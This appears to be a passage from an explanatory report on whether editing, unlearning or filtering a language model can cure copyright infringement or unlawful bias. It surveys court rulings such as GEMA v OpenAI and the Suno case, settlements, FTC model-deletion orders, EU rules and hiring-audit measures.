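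They suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is trying to prevent. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. The teams behind the two attempts offer another explanation, that a model may need some experience of harmful language to recognise and avoid it. Neither explanation has been decisively tested, but both give reason to doubt that filtering would work for stereotypes. Stereotypes are also harder to filter than toxic text, because a filter can at least recognise an insult but has nothing to detect in a sentence about a nurse finishing her shift.

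O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias and a loss of data quality among the known problems with filtering web text. A filter that misclassifies a dialect as rude would remove the writing of the people it was supposed to protect. Shi and colleagues propose keeping toxic text in a separate FlexOlmo module, which researchers could switch on to detect abuse and developers could leave off in a public chatbot. That could work for text already labelled as toxic, but every other module would still be trained on ordinary sentences that can carry bias, such as those about nurses.

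SISA can't reduce the computation needed to retrain against bias, because the sentences behind a stereotype are in every shard and the developer would have to retrain the model for every shard. If the developer later decided that pronouns should match the gender split of the workforce instead of being equal, they would have to retrain all the models again.

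## Do courts and regulators accept an edited model?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled that editing a language model ends a copyright infringement or cures unlawful bias. The rulings so far concern models as their developers released them. Judges disagree about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a copyrighted work. The answer determines whether a developer must remove a text from the model or only stop the model from reproducing it.

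### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". A regional court in Munich decided the case on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models 4 and 4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of each song with web search turned off, and it returned recognisable versions.

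OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how a user can steer a model, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose combined answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case because it was nothing like a plain request for the lyrics. They also ruled out that the model had produced the lyrics by chance, given the length and complexity of the texts.

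Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical aids. OpenAI objected that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied any particular lyric, but LG München I held that the law doesn't require one. The court compared the model to an image file whose information is scattered, and noted that an MP3 is a copy of a recording even though compression has discarded part of the sound. It did not decide how memorisation works in detail, because it was enough that the model contained the lyrics in a form it could reproduce.

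They added that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. The case didn't depend on this point, since simple prompts had been enough to reveal the copy, but it matters a lot for edited models.

European Union law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns, unless the rights-holder has opted out. The judges accepted that this exception covers copies made while preparing a training set, but held that it doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis. They wrote that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works if developers can't prevent memorisation.

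### What OpenAI was told to do

The court issued two orders, neither of which specifies how OpenAI must comply. One forbids OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its language models, and the other forbids it from copying them or making them available in the chatbot's answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that compliance may involve output restrictions, filters, licences or retraining. A filter could satisfy the order on answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so on the court's reasoning it can't satisfy the order on models. Bird & Bird also write that the court acknowledged how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but in the judgment this is OpenAI's argument. OpenAI told the court that training can't be undone and that unlearning a particular text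 is impossible in the current state of research.

OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply and warned that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. The judges refused because OpenAI had known of the infringement since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, needed only six months to train a new model. It could also take a licence. German law lets an infringer who is not at fault pay compensation instead of complying, if compliance would cause disproportionate harm. The judges denied OpenAI this option because it had been at least negligent. It had known about memorisation in its models since a 2021 study.

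GEMA did not ask LG München I to order the destruction of the models. German copyright law expressly allows destruction only where it is proportionate, but contains no such rule for orders to stop infringing. The court left open whether a general principle of proportionality might apply to those orders, and found no special hardship in any event.

The judgment also shows that reproducing a few lines can infringe copyright. For the song "Männer", the chatbot correctly reproduced only four lines, 15 words by the court's count, and invented other parts. The judges held that those lines were protected and that reproducing them in the answer infringed copyright. Fifteen words is well below the length that researchers normally require as evidence of memorisation, so an edited model could pass a standard extraction test and still produce an infringing answer.

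### The Suno ruling and the appeals

The same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, on 31 July 2026. The case concerned five compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". In LG München I (2026), the court ordered Suno to stop storing them in Germany as parameters or other data structures in its model. It also forbade Suno to use them for training in the United States or to offer a model containing them to the public in Germany. Suno would therefore not comply with the ruling just by moving the model to servers abroad.

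GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, then repeated the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each work. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the judges found that repetition alone did not steer the result. The firm expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal.

It also sets a demanding standard for suppression. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings. If an edit reduced the chance of a recognisable copy to 1% per recording, a set of 352 would still contain at least one copy about 97% of the time. GEMA argued that the safeguards Suno said it had introduced could at most prevent infringing output and did nothing about memorisation.

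Neither judgment is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. *GEMA v Suno*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, describes the OpenAI appeal as still pending after the Suno ruling, which was also open to appeal.

Many lawyers hoped that the EU Court of Justice would settle the matter in case C-250/25, referred by a Hungarian court. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of press articles. An Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the summary in the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises the Court to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on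 Like Company's articles.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses those questions anyway and thinks that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction, but he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His main advice concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering. Using them can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, and editing the weights would not prevent that. The Court had not ruled by mid-November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed the case in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, their ruling will not decide whether a model contains copies of its training texts.

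### Britain and the United States

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained outside the United Kingdom, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that an intangible object such as a set of weights could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

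The two courts disagreed partly about the law and partly about the facts. The Munich judges had seen the model produce lyrics in response to simple requests, whereas the London judge decided the case on the basis that the pictures were not stored in the weights. Her ruling therefore gives little guidance on a model that can reproduce a whole song.

According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. Some judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or earlier cases. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

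They present this as the most likely reading of current law and call the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley, a law professor, discloses that he used to represent defendants in some of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, and had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper also worked on the book extraction experiments.

### What the two approaches imply for editing

No judge has applied either approach to an edited model, so the consequences in this table are inferences:

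| Change to the model | Munich reasoning | Lemley and Cooper's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the answers, weights unchanged | The copy remains | Unclear: the text is hard to get from the service but may be easy to get from the model |
| Edit that stops recitation, with the text still recoverable from the weights | Probably still a copy | Probably no copy, unless recovery is easy |
| Retraining without the text | No copy, unless the model learned the text from near-duplicates | The same |

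The Munich judges' remark about full access to the parameters suggests that suppressing a lyric would not be enough. An expert who can recover the lyric from an edited model's weights has perceived it with technical aids. OpenAI could answer that a model that needs further training to recite the song can no longer reproduce it, and that the training creates the copy. That answer is weaker when rounding the weights restores the text, because rounding adds no information about the song.

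However, a rights-holder would find it difficult to prove that suppressed text is still in a model. GEMA showed that the lyrics were in the model by getting the chatbot to recite them. If OpenAI had successfully prevented this, GEMA would have needed other evidence. The judges mention statistical methods that measure how certain a model is of its output, but outsiders can use these only if the developer reveals the model's probabilities or weights. A developer could therefore breach the order on models without GEMA being able to prove it.

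If Lemley and Cooper's prediction is right, suppression could be enough, and much of what a model has memorised would not count as a copy even before an edit. Llama 3.1 70B memorised much of *The Da Vinci Code* too weakly for repeated sampling to produce it, so that text is not straightforward to extract. The same model's near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* clearly is straightforward to extract, and would count as a copy.

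The difficult cases lie between these two. In one, erased text returns when someone stores an edited model's weights at 4 bits each. Hobbyists routinely do this to open-weight models, so a court might well call such extraction straightforward. The same edit could be enough for a company that keeps its weights private but not for one that publishes them.

### Destruction, settlements and safeguards

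American copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of all models and training sets containing its articles. If a court decided that a model was a copy, it could grant this request but would not have to. No American court appears to have ordered the destruction of a language model on copyright grounds.

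The largest settlement so far, in Bartz v Anthropic, did not require Anthropic to edit, retrain or withdraw any model. A judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. Passages from those books could still remain in a model's weights after the files were destroyed. The plaintiffs gave up claims about Anthropic's past conduct, but not claims about what its models produce.

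In Concord v Anthropic, a dispute with music publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. The court approved the agreement in January 2025. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate, and can take unresolved disputes to the judge. The agreement relies on suppressing lyrics in the output and requires no change to the model's weights. It settled only part of the publishers' request for interim protection, and in March 2025 the judge refused the rest, a ban on using their lyrics for training while the case continued.

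The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has gone further and required companies to delete models, though none of these was a large language model and none of the cases concerned copyright:

| Company | Year | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | Face-recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Algorithms derived from children's data collected without parental consent |
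| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Customers' images and the algorithms derived from them |

The Everalbum order covers any model developed even partly with the photos. An edited model would still fit that description, however little it retained, so unlearning would not have satisfied the order. The agency was also dealing with small, specialised systems that a company could do without. It is unknown whether it would demand deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

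A licence avoids the question of removal, and many rights-holders want one. GEMA's chief executive says in *Court rules in favour of music creators*, the society's statement on the Suno ruling, that AI companies must pay for licences instead of taking its members' works for free. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the company argued that GEMA was abusing its rights by demanding an end to the copying when it really wanted to sell licences, but the judges saw nothing improper in wanting both.

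### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't require them to remove memorised works. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that also covers model output. Developers who sign it promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, if the model is open source, to warn users against them.

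A filter, or an edit that only suppresses a text, can meet this commitment. But even full compliance with the code does not protect a developer from a ruling like Munich's, because the model could still contain an unlawful copy. In the Suno case, Morrison Foerster reports, the judges held that complying with the AI Act does not replace a rights-holder's permission. They also noted that, under the code's own terms, following it does not guarantee compliance with copyright law.

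### Bias: decisions and data

Discrimination law mainly regulates how people are treated, regardless of what a model's weights contain. In the EU, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. American employment law makes a similar distinction. A 2025 executive order made cases about unintentional disadvantage a low priority for federal agencies, but rejected applicants can still sue.

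New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit of the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under a long-standing federal guideline, adverse impact is generally inferred when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The size of a gap in percentage points therefore means little by itself. If a model recommends 60% of one group and 48% of another, the gap is 12 points and the ratio is 0.8. If it recommends 20% and 8%, the gap is still 12 points, but the ratio is 0.4.

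By this measure, an edit that improves a StereoSet score has no legal value unless it also changes decisions. Karvonen and Marks's edit is more relevant because it reduced the gaps in simulated interview decisions. Those gaps favoured Black and female candidates, and American law protects White and male applicants on the same terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025. A correction can also create legal risk, because federal law forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. An edit that raises one group's scores might fall under that ban if a court treated the model's screening as such a test. Moving the model's internal representation of every candidate to the same midpoint looks safer, but no court has considered it.

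The AI Act focuses more on how a system is made. It classifies systems such as those used for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative training, validation and test data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Other duties cover risk management, accuracy and human oversight of the finished system. None of these duties limits biased associations in the weights.

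An edit could be one measure for managing risk, but it would not make an unrepresentative training set representative, so a provider who relied on editing alone would probably still fall short of the duties on data. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have the lighter duty of documenting their methods for detecting bias in training data, where applicable.

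The Rite Aid case shows that a regulator can respond to bias by demanding deletion. The chain's face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it did so more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The agency ordered the deletions and banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, rather than asking it to correct the system.

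### Unlearning as a form of compliance

The closest thing to official recognition of unlearning concerns personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discussed how developers can reduce the harm from a model trained on personal data. One suggestion was to let people report that a model has memorised their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and evaluate unlearning techniques to address it. The Board did not endorse a particular technique or say how a developer should prove that it had worked. It also said that a regulator may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the model itself.
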